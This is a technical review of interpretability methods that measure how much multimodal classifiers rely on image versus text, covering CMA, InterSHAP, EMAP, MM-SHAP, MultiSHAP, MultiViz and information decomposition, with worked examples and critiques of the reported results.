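The search runs many candidate pairs of image and text in parallel. The classifier scores them as they develop, and the program keeps more copies of those that lower the probability of the original answer. It accepts a candidate if the predicted class changes and the new class remains after several rounds of adding noise to the image and removing it. Among the accepted candidates, it keeps a few that are close to the original, preferring those whose edited texts differ from one another. If it accepts none, it keeps the candidate with the lowest score for the original answer and marks the search as unsuccessful.

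For each reference, the classifier then evaluates four inputs: the edited pair, the original image with the edited text, the edited image with the original text, and the original pair. The score is the log-odds of the original answer, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier assigns to that answer. Log-odds of −1, 0, 1 and 4 correspond to probabilities of about 0.27, 0.50, 0.73 and 0.98. Each score is 1 lower than in the worked example, so the main effects and the interaction are the same.

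CMA averages the scores over the references it kept. The three effects then add up exactly to the difference between the original log-odds and the average log-odds of the references. To compare inputs, Hasić and colleagues also express each effect's absolute value as a percentage of the sum of all three absolute values. The worked example would give 20% for the image, 40% for the text and 40% for the interaction.

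The method needs only class probabilities, not the network's weights or gradients. It takes 45 to 71 seconds per input on one graphics processor, so Hasić and colleagues recommend it for checks that don't have to run in real time.

### Classifiers with a known answer

To test the method, Hasić and colleagues built classifiers for which they could control the modality each relied on. Each input paired a colored handwritten digit with a text record containing an independently chosen number. One classifier had to name the digit in the image, and another had to name the number in the text. Both used Gemma-3-4B, a model that processes images and text, with a small classifier on top. The image classifier was right on 95.4% of test inputs and the text classifier on 100%.

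CMA ranked the correct modality first for all 100 inputs tested per classifier, in each of three runs. On average, it assigned 87.7% to the image in the image classifier and 88.5% to the text in the text classifier. This is strong evidence that CMA can identify a clearly dominant modality, but weaker evidence that its percentages are accurate, since the experiment doesn't establish what the correct percentages would be.

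They also planted shortcuts, cues that reveal the label but are irrelevant to the task. In a digit dataset, a small marker in the corner of 2% of the images indicated a zero, and a "Site" line in 2% of the text records revealed the class. In OpenI, a collection of chest X-rays with reports, 6% of 2,182 studies had a hospital mark on their images that indicated an abnormal result. They tested only inputs where the classifier followed the shortcut despite contradictory evidence.

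The shortcuts changed the average attributions considerably. In the digit dataset, the corner marker raised the image's share from 39.6% to 74.9%, and the "Site" line raised the text's share from 41.2% to 72.9%. In OpenI, the text's share was 71.7% without a shortcut, while the image's share was 77.7% with the hospital mark.

A high share for one modality doesn't by itself indicate a fault, because the image may contain the decisive evidence. Hasić and colleagues therefore compared each input's three signed effects with those of 200 digit inputs or 100 X-ray studies from the same classifier. They ranked an input as more unusual the farther it was from its 25th-nearest neighbor in that comparison set. At a threshold of 10%, the method flagged every image-shortcut case, 73.8% of the text-shortcut cases and no ordinary input.

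The absence of false alarms is only weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because there were at most 15 ordinary digit inputs and 10 ordinary X-ray studies. If the true rate were 18%, a sample of 15 would produce no alarms about one time in 20. The method could also miss a common shortcut, because many inputs in the comparison group would have the same pattern.

The edits can also show which feature within a modality the classifier relied on. One classifier labeled a handwritten 7 as a 0 because of the corner marker. Removing the marker changed the answer to 7, while editing only the text left it at 0. For image shortcuts, Hasić and colleagues compared the edited region with the planted cue by dividing the area they shared by the total area they covered. Their method scored 0.97 for the digits and 0.84 for the X-rays, while the best of the other methods they compared scored 0.56 and 0.15.

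Two further experiments are harder to interpret. In one, Hasić and colleagues gradually erased a modality's content, and its attribution fell to zero. This must happen at complete erasure, because the original and edited versions of that modality are then identical. In the other, they had a commercial model, Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, answer questions about 47 skin cases. The text's share of the attribution averaged 29.8% for the shortest descriptions and 52.7% for the longest. They take this as correct attribution, but nobody knows how much the model relied on each modality, and the longer descriptions may belong to different kinds of cases.

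### Earlier methods based on accuracy

Researchers long relied on a simpler test, in which they removed or changed a modality and measured how much accuracy fell. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing turned this test into a score in *Perceptual Score* (2021). To score the image modality, for example, they replace each input's image with that of another randomly chosen input, then divide the drop in accuracy by a normalizing value. The score measures how much the classifier's success depends on having the correct image when it has the correct text. It can be negative if the correct images make the classifier less accurate.

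Random replacements make the score harder to interpret. With two equally common classes, about half of the replacement images come from the same class as the original. A perfect classifier that relied entirely on the image would therefore be right about half the time, and dividing its drop in accuracy by its original accuracy would give a score of about 0.5. In *SHAPE*, Hu, Li and Zhou (2022) proposed calculating the score separately for replacements from the same class and from other classes.

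SHAPE uses the Shapley formula with accuracy as $v$. It gives a contribution score for each modality and a cooperation score, which is the interaction when there are two modalities. Suppose a classifier's accuracy is 50% with neither modality and 90% with the image, the text or both. SHAPE gives each modality a contribution of 20 percentage points, before normalization, and a cooperation of −40, because the modalities provide the same information. Removing either modality from the full input leaves accuracy at 90%, so that test alone would suggest that neither matters.

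Hu and colleagues found that networks tended to rely on the dominant modality when the other only added complementary information. In a collection of tweets with images, a network trained on the text alone predicted sentiment as well as networks that used both. The networks did learn to combine the inputs when the task required it, as in deciding whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. (Hu and colleagues treated the two sentences as separate modalities.)

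Empirical multimodally-additive function projection (EMAP) addresses a narrower question, whether interactions improve a classifier's accuracy. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, run the trained classifier on every combination of the $N$ texts and $N$ images in a test set, including mismatched ones. They then replace each prediction with

$$\hat f(t_i, v_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j f(t_i, v_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_j f(t_j, v_i) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j,k} f(t_j, v_k)$$

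Here $f(t, v)$ is the classifier's score for text $t$ and image $v$. The first term is the text's average score across all images, the second is the image's average across all texts, and the third corrects for counting the overall average twice. The result is the closest approximation to $f$, in squared error, that adds a text effect to an image effect.

In the worked example, the four combinations of two texts and two images score 0, 1, 2 and 5. EMAP replaces these scores with −0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 4.5, so that changing the image always adds 2 and changing the text always adds 3. In this small case, these steps equal the Shapley values.

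Hessel and Lee first tested EMAP on tasks designed to require both modalities. LXMERT, a model that answers questions about pictures, fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on the VQA2 dataset and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA. They then tested seven tasks involving social media posts, which had not been balanced to require both modalities. On six of these, EMAP made practically no difference. For one set of tweets, the best classifier, a support vector machine that can multiply text and image features together, identified sentiment correctly 80.9% of the time, compared with 76.1% for a linear model. With interactions removed by EMAP, it still reached 80.7%, so almost none of its advantage over the linear model came from interactions between text and image.

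The classifiers' scores may still contain interactions. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 1 if both modalities have a certain feature and 0 otherwise. Relative to an input with neither feature, the main effects are 0 and the interaction is 1. EMAP changes the scores to 0.75 when both features are present, 0.25 when one is and −0.25 when neither is. A threshold of 0.5 gives the same answers for both sets of scores, so accuracy doesn't change. Hessel and Lee note that additive scores can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of one text feature and one image feature.

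### Measuring contributions without accuracy

Accuracy can also hide a modality's influence. A classifier may rely on the image and still be wrong, so removing the image doesn't reduce its accuracy. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) gives another example, in which a model must decide whether a caption matches a picture. The model correctly rejects a caption about a cat for a picture of a dog. It also rejects the caption when the picture is blank, so its accuracy doesn't change, even if it used the picture of the dog to reject the caption the first time.

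They considered this one reason earlier studies disagreed. Gat and colleagues had found that text mattered more than images across the models they tested, while another group found the reverse. The two groups also used different tasks, which may explain some of the disagreement. The second group removed parts of the input and had models predict hidden words or image regions.

MM-SHAP calculates Shapley values from the model's output, whether or not the answer is correct. The players are individual words and image patches. The method hides different combinations of them, using a mask symbol for words and black squares for patches, and estimates each one's value from a random sample of combinations. The text's share is

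$$\text{T-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j| + \sum_{j \in \text{image}} |\phi_j|}$$

and the image has the rest. Parcalabescu and Frank applied it to six models and found that CLIP used both modalities about equally, LXMERT relied more on the image, and four versions of a model called ALBEF relied more on the text. This contradicted the common assumption that all such models neglect the same modality.

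InterSHAP measures the share that belongs to neither modality alone. *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models* (Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, 2024) treats each modality as a player and separates the main effects from the interaction, as in the worked example. InterSHAP is the absolute value of the interaction divided by the sum of the absolute values of the main effects and the interaction, or 40% for the scores 0, 1, 2 and 5. It needs no labels and can be computed for one input or a whole dataset.

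In a test with artificial data, the correct answer depended either on one modality or on a comparison that required both. For the one-modality task, InterSHAP was 0% for functions that solved it exactly and 0.2% for trained neural networks. For the comparison task, it was 99.7% and 98.0%. When the data contained no useful information, it was 57.8%. A high score therefore shows that the modalities interact in the network's output, but not that the interaction is useful.

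For tasks that required every modality, the score fell to 88.8% with three modalities and 64.1% with four. The networks may have learned these tasks less well, but the formula can also lower the score. Suppose the output is 1 when all four modalities are present and 0 otherwise. Each modality's Shapley value is 0.25. The formula assigns each modality pairwise interactions that add up to 0.5, leaving a main effect of −0.25. In absolute values, the interactions total 2 and the main effects total 1, so InterSHAP is 67% even though the modalities have an effect only together.

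Hasić and colleagues compared these methods on their two controlled digit classifiers.

| Method | Image share, image classifier | Correct modality first | Text share, text classifier | Correct modality first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SHAP | 45.0% | 28% | 64.6% | 97% |
| InterSHAP | 91.2% | 100% | 91.9% | 100% |
| CMA | 87.7% | 100% | 88.5% | 100% |

InterSHAP identified the dominant modality as reliably as CMA and was about as good at detecting shortcuts. CMA's main advantage is that it provides edits a person can inspect. MM-SHAP and four other methods did clearly better on one classifier than on the other, as expected of methods that tend to favor one modality.

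MM-SHAP may have done poorly on the image classifier because it adds up absolute values. Suppose five irrelevant words have estimated values of +0.03 and another five have −0.03. These values sum to zero, but their absolute values sum to 0.3. An image patch with a real effect of 0.3 would then get only half the credit.

### What replaces a missing modality

All these methods must replace the original input with something else, and the choice of replacement can change the result. Suppose the score is the image evidence multiplied by the text evidence, and both are 3, so the score is 9. Removing one modality completely reduces its evidence to 0 and the score to 0, while a small edit reduces its evidence to 2 and the score to 6.

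| Evidence in the reference | Neither restored | One restored | Both restored | Main effects | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 and 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 2 and 2 | 1 |

For the same classifier and input, the interaction share is 100% with the empty reference and 20% with the nearby one. Neither figure is wrong, because the first reflects what the classifier does without any evidence and the second reflects what would change this particular answer.

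Blank inputs can also cause failures that have little to do with how the classifier normally works. In Hasić and colleagues' comparison, SHAPE attributed 87.8% of the image classifier's performance to the interaction between image and text and only 10% to the image, although the classifier had been trained to ignore the text. Hu and colleagues replace one missing modality with zeros and predict the most common class when both are missing, which gives about 10% accuracy with ten equally common digits. If Hasić and colleagues did the same, and the image, text and interaction effects were all positive, the classifier's accuracy with the text blanked out was only about 19%. The classifier probably needed text of the usual form, even though the content was irrelevant.

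One response is to repeat the analysis with several replacements. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) applies InterSHAP to networks that predict brain tumor patients' survival from tissue images and gene activity. It replaces a missing modality with the average embedding, then checks the results by using zeros and other patients' embeddings instead. Similar results across replacements would make a conclusion more credible, though all the replacements could still be unlike real inputs.

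CMA addresses the problem by generating realistic edits near the original, so its results depend on how it searches for them. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier guides both the proposal and selection of text edits, but only the selection of image edits. The search could therefore tend to change one modality more than the other. The results varied little between three random seeds, but all three runs used the same search procedure and would share any such bias.

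The measured interaction also depends on the scale of the score. If the log-odds are −2 with neither modality, and the image and text each add 3 regardless of the other, there is no interaction in the log-odds. The probabilities are about 0.12 with neither modality, 0.73 with either one alone and 0.98 with both. Their interaction is −0.36, because a probability can't rise above 1. InterSHAP normally uses probabilities and CMA uses log-odds, so their interaction shares aren't directly comparable. The tumor study uses the logarithm of the predicted risk because effects that the network adds are multiplied in the risk itself.

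The study's worked example has a different problem, which is that it counts only half of the interaction. The scores are 0 with neither modality, 0.4 and 0.6 with one, and 1.05 with both. The study gives the interaction as 0.025, or 2.4% of the total, but InterSHAP's definition adds the interaction's two halves, which gives 0.05, or 4.8%.

### Mixed inputs and lost directions

Most of these methods measure one modality's effect by pairing an image with text that doesn't belong to it, such as an X-ray of a fluid-filled lung with a report describing a healthy chest. A classifier would rarely have seen such pairs in training, so its response could reflect the mismatch rather than its usual reliance on either modality. CMA has the same problem. It checks that the edited image and edited text together change the prediction, but it evaluates the two mixed inputs without checking whether they make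 sense.

Hessel and Lee deliberately use mismatched pairs, following earlier work on interpreting statistical models. Real texts and images are correlated, so averaging a text's score only over images that naturally occur with it would credit the text with what those images contribute. Mismatched pairs separate the two effects, but they also give the classifier unfamiliar inputs, though mismatches are normal for a classifier that judges whether a caption fits a picture.

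Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, object that MM-SHAP loses the direction of each contribution, leaves out interactions and is sensitive to masking. They propose a measure based on information decomposition instead. Parcalabescu and Frank used absolute values on purpose, to measure whether the model used a word or patch, regardless of which answer it supported.

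That is reasonable for measuring use, but the share can't explain a decision. If the image adds 4 to the log-odds of an answer, the text subtracts 3 and there is no interaction, the shares are 57% and 43%, the same as if the text had added 3. CMA's percentages have the same weakness, but CMA also keeps the signed effects and uses them to find unusual predictions.

Global InterSHAP, the version for a whole dataset, averages each effect across inputs before taking the absolute value, so effects in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the image adds 1 to the output for one input and subtracts 1 for another, the text has no main effect, and the interaction is 0.1 for both. The image's average effect is zero, so global InterSHAP is 100%. The score for each input separately is about 9%. Wenderoth and colleagues recommend the global version for describing a dataset because it prevents opposing effects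 from inflating the score. Reporting both versions would reveal cases like this one.

### How uncertain a contribution is

A single contribution score for a modality doesn't show how much its contribution varies between cases. In *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals*, Chandy, Johnson and colleagues (2026) calculate an interval for each modality. They train a separate model for every combination of modalities on half of the data, and score each combination by how much it reduces prediction error compared with a model that uses no modalities. From these scores they calculate each modality's Shapley value for every case in the other half. They then estimate how the Shapley values depend on a case's features, and give each modality in a new case an interval meant to contain its Shapley value with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

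The method builds on conformal inference, which uses data held back from training to set the width of an interval. The coverage guarantee requires the new case to come from the same source as the earlier ones, or from a source that differs in a specified way. The guarantee also includes a correction for smoothing in the estimate, so coverage can fall somewhat short of the target.

Training separate models avoids having to invent a replacement for a missing modality, but the values show how useful a modality is to models trained with and without it, not whether one finished classifier relied on it. The intervals also don't show how much the values would change if the models were retrained. The number of modality combinations grows quickly, from 8 for three modalities to 1,024 for ten.

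In one test, Chandy and colleagues divided images of handwritten digits into nine patches and treated each patch as a modality. The center patch was the most useful on average, but for some images their method selected another. They also used a dataset of 557 people from an Alzheimer's study to predict cognitive scores from brain scans and measurements of two proteins, amyloid and tau. Most of the improvement in prediction came from the first two modalities the method selected.

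Chandy and colleagues' conclusions about subgroups need more caution. Scans contributed significantly for women (p = 0.0002) but not for men (p = 1.00). The test detects only positive contributions, so a p-value this close to 1 means the estimated contribution for men was negative. The paper has 36 such tests, of which one or two would fall below 0.05 by chance even if no modality mattered. The test also treats values from one fitted curve as independent measurements, which can make the p-values far too small.

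### InterSHAP as a check on training

Researchers now use these scores to test whether a new training method makes a network combine its modalities. *MSCR* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) extends MCR, an earlier method that keeps one modality from dominating. Its method penalizes the fusion network if its output changes too much when a modality is shuffled, and rewards it for outperforming the average of separate single-modality predictions. The paper compares the two methods on networks that recognize emotions, events and actions from video and sound.

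| Dataset | InterSHAP, MCR | InterSHAP, MSCR | Accuracy, MCR | Accuracy, MSCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D (emotions) | 5.22% | 10.31% | 85.1% | 86.4% |
| AVE (events) | 4.74% | 9.16% | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| UCF101 (actions) | 12.10% | 18.21% | 52.9% | 54.4% |

The interaction share rose in all three cases by more than the variation between runs, but more than 80% of the output still came from the separate effects of video and sound. The scores also don't show that the additional interactions caused the higher accuracy, because InterSHAP doesn't measure whether predictions are correct. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports smaller increases with another training method, from 5.78% to 7.32% on a humor dataset and from 1.34% to 2.54% on medical data. It calls these increases strong evidence of richer interactions, but they are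 evidence only that interaction increased, not that the model used it better.

Chen and colleagues' other test, which they call conditional recovery, does use the correct answers. It measures how often the combined network was right on inputs that both single-modality predictors got wrong. This rate rose from 5.92% to 9.98% on CREMA-D and from 6.93% to 12.95% on AVE.

A network can correctly classify inputs that both single-modality predictors get wrong, even without any interaction between the modalities. Suppose the video predictor gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 to anger, fear and joy, and the sound predictor gives 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50. If the correct answer is fear, both are wrong. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.45 for fear and 0.275 for each of the others, so the combined prediction is correct. With only two classes, averaging can't do this, because if both predictors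 favor the wrong class, their average does too.

Recovery increased most on the two-class task of judging from video and text whether speakers in CMU-MOSI were positive or negative. The rate rose from 4.85% to 34.35%, while overall accuracy rose only from 75.3% to 76.8%. Either both single-modality predictors were wrong on only a few utterances, or the network lost accuracy on others. Each network also has its own single-modality predictors, so the two rates may refer to different utterances. Testing both networks on the same utterances and applying EMAP to each would show how much of the accuracy gain depends on interactions between video and text.

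## Tracing a prediction to image patches, words and hidden features

CMA and InterSHAP divide a prediction between whole modalities. A doctor checking the chest X-ray classifier would also want to know which part of the image and which words of the report affected the prediction, and how the hidden layers represented them. Three methods provide this detail. MultiSHAP scores pairs of image patches and words for a single prediction. MultiViz helps people name the units of a hidden layer. A method based on information theory estimates how much information each modality's embeddings contain about the output over a whole dataset.

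All three produce plausible explanations. An explanation is faithful if it also describes what the network does. One way to check this is to change the part it identifies and see whether the output changes accordingly.

### A score for every patch and word

Wang and Wang (2025), in *MultiSHAP*, use image patches and words as the players, as MM-SHAP does, but score them in pairs. They cut an image into 49 square patches, and hide a patch with zeros and a word with a mask symbol. If $v(S)$ is the network's score for an answer when it receives only the pieces in the set $S$, the interaction of patch $i$ and word $j$ is

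$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

This is the interaction that InterSHAP measures, but between one patch and one word, with the pieces in $S$ visible. The Shapley interaction index averages this interaction over all sets $S$ of the other pieces, giving each set size the same total weight.

The result is a matrix with a row for each patch and a column for each word. An entry is positive if the pair raises the score by more than the patch and the word do separately, and negative if it raises the score by less. Wang and Wang call positive entries synergistic and negative entries suppressive. Their synergy ratio is the sum of the positive entries divided by the sum of the absolute values of all entries, so it exceeds 0.5 when the positive entries outweigh the negative ones in total.

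The exact index takes far too much computation. The question "Are both dogs white?" has five tokens if the question mark counts as one, so the matrix has 245 entries, and each is an average over $2^{52}$ sets, about 4.5 quadrillion. Wang and Wang sample 128 sets instead, which takes 70 seconds per input on a laptop. A sampled set helps to estimate an entry only if it contains neither the patch nor the word. If every piece has an even chance of being in the set, each entry is estimated from about 32 differences.

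Wang and Wang describe two ways of drawing the sets. In the text, they spread the samples over different set sizes, which fits the definition. In their algorithm, they draw sets uniformly at random, so about 96% of the sets would contain between 20 and 34 of the 54 pieces. The network would almost never receive a nearly complete input, and the average would estimate a different index.

### A brown dog and a white dog

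In one of Wang and Wang's examples, the visual question-answering network ViLT correctly answers "no" when asked whether both dogs in a picture are white. Patches on the brown dog have strong positive entries. The word "white" has negative entries with patches on the white dog. The positive entries add up to 32.74 and the negative ones to 46.64, for a synergy ratio of about 41%. Wang and Wang conclude that suppression helped the network by filtering out the misleading white dog.

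The score is for the answer "no", so the definition suggests a different reading. Suppose the score is 1 with neither the white-dog patch nor the word "white", 1 with only the patch, 2 with only the word and 0.5 with both. The entry is then $0.5 - 1 - 2 + 1 = -1.5$. Together, the patch and the word make "no" less likely, so they count as evidence for "yes", and the network answers "no" in spite of them rather than by filtering anything out.

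A negative entry can also mean that a patch and a word are redundant, like a negative cooperation score in SHAPE. Masking could also cause a negative entry. A patch of zeros is black or gray, depending on how the software scales pixels, so hiding the white dog replaces it with a dark area. That could make "no" more likely for a reason unrelated to the original photograph. Replacing the dog with a brown one, and in a second test with a different white one, would keep the picture realistic and show whether the dog's color matters.

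The choice of score matters even more when the network's answer is wrong. Asked for the color of a bottle top, the network answered "orange" instead of "white". Wang and Wang attribute the error to colorful objects lower in the refrigerator, which have strong positive entries. This explanation makes sense if the score is for "orange". They describe it as the score of the predicted answer, but their formula defines the symbol as the correct answer. If the score is for "white", the same entries would mean that the colorful objects supported the correct answer.

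Their caption examples are more convincing. CLIP compared a photograph of a baby holding a banana with a correct caption and with one that mentioned a watermelon in the other hand. The banana patches had positive entries with the correct caption and negative entries with the false one. The researchers changed the text in a known way and the matrix changed in the expected direction, although two details of the caption changed at once.

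The dataset averages are less informative. In samples of 500 inputs, the average synergy ratio was 0.515 for general questions about pictures, 0.517 for diagnosing rare diseases from faces, 0.558 for MSCOCO captions and 0.537 for Flickr30K captions. Sampling error pushes this ratio toward 0.5 because it adds to the positive and negative sums alike. If the true values of all 245 entries in the dog example were zero and each estimate had a standard error of 0.1, each sum would still be about 10. A ratio near 0.5 can therefore come from balanced interactions or mostly from noise.

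Wang and Wang also report that the ratio was highest for the syndrome with the most distinctive faces (0.61), lower for one with more variable features (0.59) and lowest for one with few facial signs (0.54). They expected this order, but three groups would fall into any given order by chance one time in six. They call the method faithful but don't report the obvious test of removing the highest-scoring pairs and comparing the effect with that of removing random pairs.

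### From a hidden unit to a concept

MultiSHAP treats the network as a black box between the input and the score. An earlier toolkit also looks at the last hidden layer. Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *MultiViz*, divide the explanation of a multimodal network into four stages: the importance of each modality, the interactions between modalities, the features in the last hidden layer, and the way those features combine into a prediction. (The lead researcher is not the Liang of *Mind the Gap*.)

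The first stage uses existing attribution methods to highlight important words or image regions. For the second, the toolkit offers EMAP and a new method based on derivatives. If the output is $f(t, v) = t + 2v + 3tv$ for a text value $t$ and an image value $v$, then

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial t\,\partial v} = 3$$

The separate effects of $t$ and $v$ vanish, leaving only their interaction. To find which pixels the word "birds" interacts with, the program differentiates the output with respect to that word's vector, sums the components of the result, and differentiates that sum with respect to every pixel. In one example, this highlights all the birds in the picture.

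Liang and colleagues argue that mixed derivatives are enough to detect any interaction, but this fails for functions with sharp corners. The output $\max(0, t+v)$ can't be written as a text effect plus an image effect, yet its mixed derivative is zero at almost every input. By this test, networks built only from functions like this one would seem to have no interactions. Adding up the components of the first derivative can also cancel effects of opposite sign.

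The third stage is used to interpret a single feature, Liang and colleagues' term for a unit of the last hidden layer. The local part applies the highlighting methods from the first two stages to the unit's value instead of the network's output, to show which words and image regions activate the unit in the current input. The global part finds the other inputs in the dataset that activate the unit most strongly and applies the same highlighting to them. A person then looks for what the examples have in common.

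Choosing a name for a unit depends on both the inputs it responds to and the parts of them that are highlighted. One unit responded to photographs of people playing sports. The highlights fell on the people holding sports equipment, so users named the unit after the equipment. If the highlights had fallen on the ground in the same photographs, users would have had to call it something like "outdoor ground". For another unit, the highlighted words were "counter", "countertop" and "wall", which suggested that it responded to questions about materials.

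The fourth stage estimates how much each unit counts toward the answer. It fits a linear model to the layer's activation vectors:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_\beta\ \frac{1}{2N}\lVert M\beta - y\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1\lVert\beta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2$$

Each row of $M$ is one activation vector, $y$ contains the outputs to predict, and $\beta$ contains a weight for each unit. The $\lambda_1$ penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, which leaves only a few units to inspect. A unit with value 2 and weight 0.5 adds 1 to the score.

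These weights belong to the new linear model, not the original network. If several units carry nearly the same information, the penalty can drop one that the network uses. To find out whether the network depends on a unit, one has to change the unit's value inside the network.

### What the user studies measured

Liang and colleagues tested whether the four stages help people predict a network's answers, including its wrong ones. They recruited 21 people, three for each of seven versions of the display, and gave each person 20 inputs. The table shows the percentage of answers that people predicted correctly with each of the five main versions.

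| Display | Questions about pictures | Film genres | Sentiment in videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| importance of each modality | 55.0 | 50.0 | 71.7 |
| plus interactions | 65.0 | 53.7 | 76.7 |
| plus what activates the top units in this input | 61.7 | 56.7 | 78.3 |
| plus other inputs that activate them | 71.7 | 61.7 | 100.0 |
| plus the units' weights | 81.7 | 65.0 | 100.0 |

For the questions about pictures, correct predictions rose from 33 out of 60 (55.0%) to 49 out of 60 (81.7%). Different people used each version, so differences in skill could explain part of the increase. A larger test of the full display with 100 inputs gave 80%, which at least makes the higher figure credible.

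But people can guess an answer correctly without understanding how the network reached it. If the other inputs that activate a unit mostly have the answer "blue", a user can guess "blue" and ignore the highlighted regions. Results from the two remaining versions suggest that this happened to some extent. Users who saw only the similar inputs and the weights were right 71.7% of the time, while those who saw the current input's highlights and the weights were right 51.7%.

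In a second study, 15 people named hidden units. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.18 when they saw only the current input's highlights, 0.60 when they also saw similar inputs, and 0.69 when those inputs were highlighted too. In a third study, ten people sorted a network's errors into failures to perceive one modality, to relate the modalities, or to draw the right conclusion from them. Their agreement without visualizations was 0.05 on one dataset and 0.14 on another. With MultiViz, it was 0.67 and 0.60.

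Liang and colleagues used confidence and agreement because nobody knew the correct names or error types. But five people who see the same misleading examples can agree on a wrong name.

The best evidence that people named a hidden unit correctly comes from a software bug. Liang and colleagues looked for the five units most active when LXMERT answered questions about pictures incorrectly, and users found that two of them responded to questions about color. The network was right only 5.5% of the time when either its answer or the correct one was "blue". The researchers then searched the code and found that a widely used version of LXMERT's image encoder swapped the red and blue channels. A typical orange has red, green and blue values of 255, 165 and 0. Swapping red and blue gives 0, 165 and 255, a bright blue, and the network did confuse blue with orange.

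Using the units, the researchers identified the right concept but the wrong stage as the source of the errors. Users had classified the errors as failures of prediction, made after the model had perceived the image and the question correctly. The bug was in how the image was prepared before it reached the network. The highlights showed that LXMERT used the right object, but they couldn't show that the object had the wrong color.

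Liang and colleagues also report that MultiViz passes two standard sanity checks, because its pictures change when the input or the network changes. For the second check, they compared two different trained networks. Giving one network random weights would have been a stricter test, because even a poor method could pick up some of the many differences between two trained networks.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

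A name for a hidden unit doesn't show how much of a layer's information comes from one modality. Amit and colleagues use partial information decomposition for this. It starts from mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $T$ be the text embedding, $V$ the image embedding and $Y$ the network's output. The information that text and image together give about the output has four parts:

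$$I(T, V; Y) = R + U_T + U_V + S$$

$R$ is redundant information, which either modality provides alone. $U_T$ is information unique to the text, and $U_V$ is information unique to the image. $S$ is synergistic information, which is available only when both are known.

To separate the parts, the method considers every way of re-pairing texts with images that leaves the relation between text and output, and between image and output, as it was. The unique information in the text is

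$$U_T = \min_q I_q(T; Y \mid V)$$

where $q$ runs over those re-pairings and $I_q(T; Y \mid V)$ is what the text still reveals once the image is known. Synergy is the total information minus the smallest total that any re-pairing gives. The table applies these definitions to a text bit and an image bit, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The bits are independent except in the second row.

| Output | Redundant | Unique to text | Unique to image | Synergistic |
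|---|---|---|---|---|
| copies the text | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| copies both, which are always equal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| is 1 if exactly one is 1 ("exclusive or") | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| is 1 if both are 1 ("and") | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

"Exclusive or" is pure synergy. Knowing only the text bit or only the image bit leaves the output equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the two bits together determine it. Amit and colleagues describe "and" as having little redundancy and some unique information, but their formulas give no unique information, because text and image have the same relation to the output and one permitted re-pairing makes the two bits always equal.

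They then turn the decomposition into a score for each modality. The text's share is

$$C_T = \frac{U_T}{U_T + U_V}$$

The score leaves out redundancy and synergy, although Amit and colleagues present it as capturing interactions too. For "exclusive or", the score is zero divided by zero. Estimation errors of 0.02 bits for text and 0.01 bits for the image would produce a text share of 67%, which would look like a real result.

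### Estimating bits from a layer

Embeddings are lists of continuous numbers, and hardly any two are the same, so one can't just count how often each occurs. Amit and colleagues first use k-means to sort the text embeddings, image embeddings and outputs into clusters, then count how often the clusters occur together. To find the re-pairing they need, they start from a table of reference probabilities and repeatedly rescale its rows and columns until the totals match the counts. They then update the reference and repeat the process up to 50 times. The method doesn't require training another network and works for any layer whose embeddings are accessible.

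The scores worked as intended on artificial data with known rules. Adding two independent variables gave each a share of about 50%, and multiplying one of them by 10 or 100 increased its share.

Across four vision-language models and five datasets, the text's share ranged only from 48.6% to 65.2%. On VQA, a set of questions about pictures, it ranged from 53.6% to 60.9%. The smallest model, SmolVLM, had the highest text share on VQA and on NLVR2, where a model must check a statement against two pictures. Amit and colleagues attribute this to SmolVLM's weaker image encoder.

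They also traced the four parts through the layers of two models on science questions. In LLaVA, redundancy was highest in the first layer and then fell quickly, while the unique parts stayed stable. In SmolVLM, the information unique to text varied between 0.57 and 0.85 bits, and synergy between 0.25 and 0.48. These numbers measure what the layers contain, which may differ from what the model uses to produce its output.

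A perturbation test by Amit and colleagues raises doubts about their shares. When they replaced the text with meaningless filler, the text's share fell only from 57.4% to 52.3%, though one would expect filler to reveal almost nothing about the output. (They write that the share rose, but their table shows the drop.)

Some of what remained could be due to chance. With 1,000 inputs and 20 clusters each for text and output, two unrelated sets of embeddings would appear to share roughly a quarter of a bit, as much as some of the quantities measured in SmolVLM. Shuffling the outputs among the inputs and repeating the calculation would show how large this error is in practice.

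The embeddings may also mix the modalities. In a layer where words can receive information from the image, the vector at a filler word can contain information about the picture, which the method would then attribute to the text. Any method that divides a post-fusion layer by position has this limit, and better estimation can't remove it.

### Changing a feature and watching the answer

The three methods explain different things, so each needs its own test of faithfulness.

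| Method | What it explains | Main source of error | A test that changes the named part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiSHAP | one prediction | unrealistic masked inputs, few samples | replace the patch with a realistic alternative |
| MultiViz | a hidden unit and its weight | a name that fits the examples by coincidence | set the unit to another value |
| Information decomposition | a layer over a dataset | chance associations, mixed embeddings | replace one modality and estimate again |

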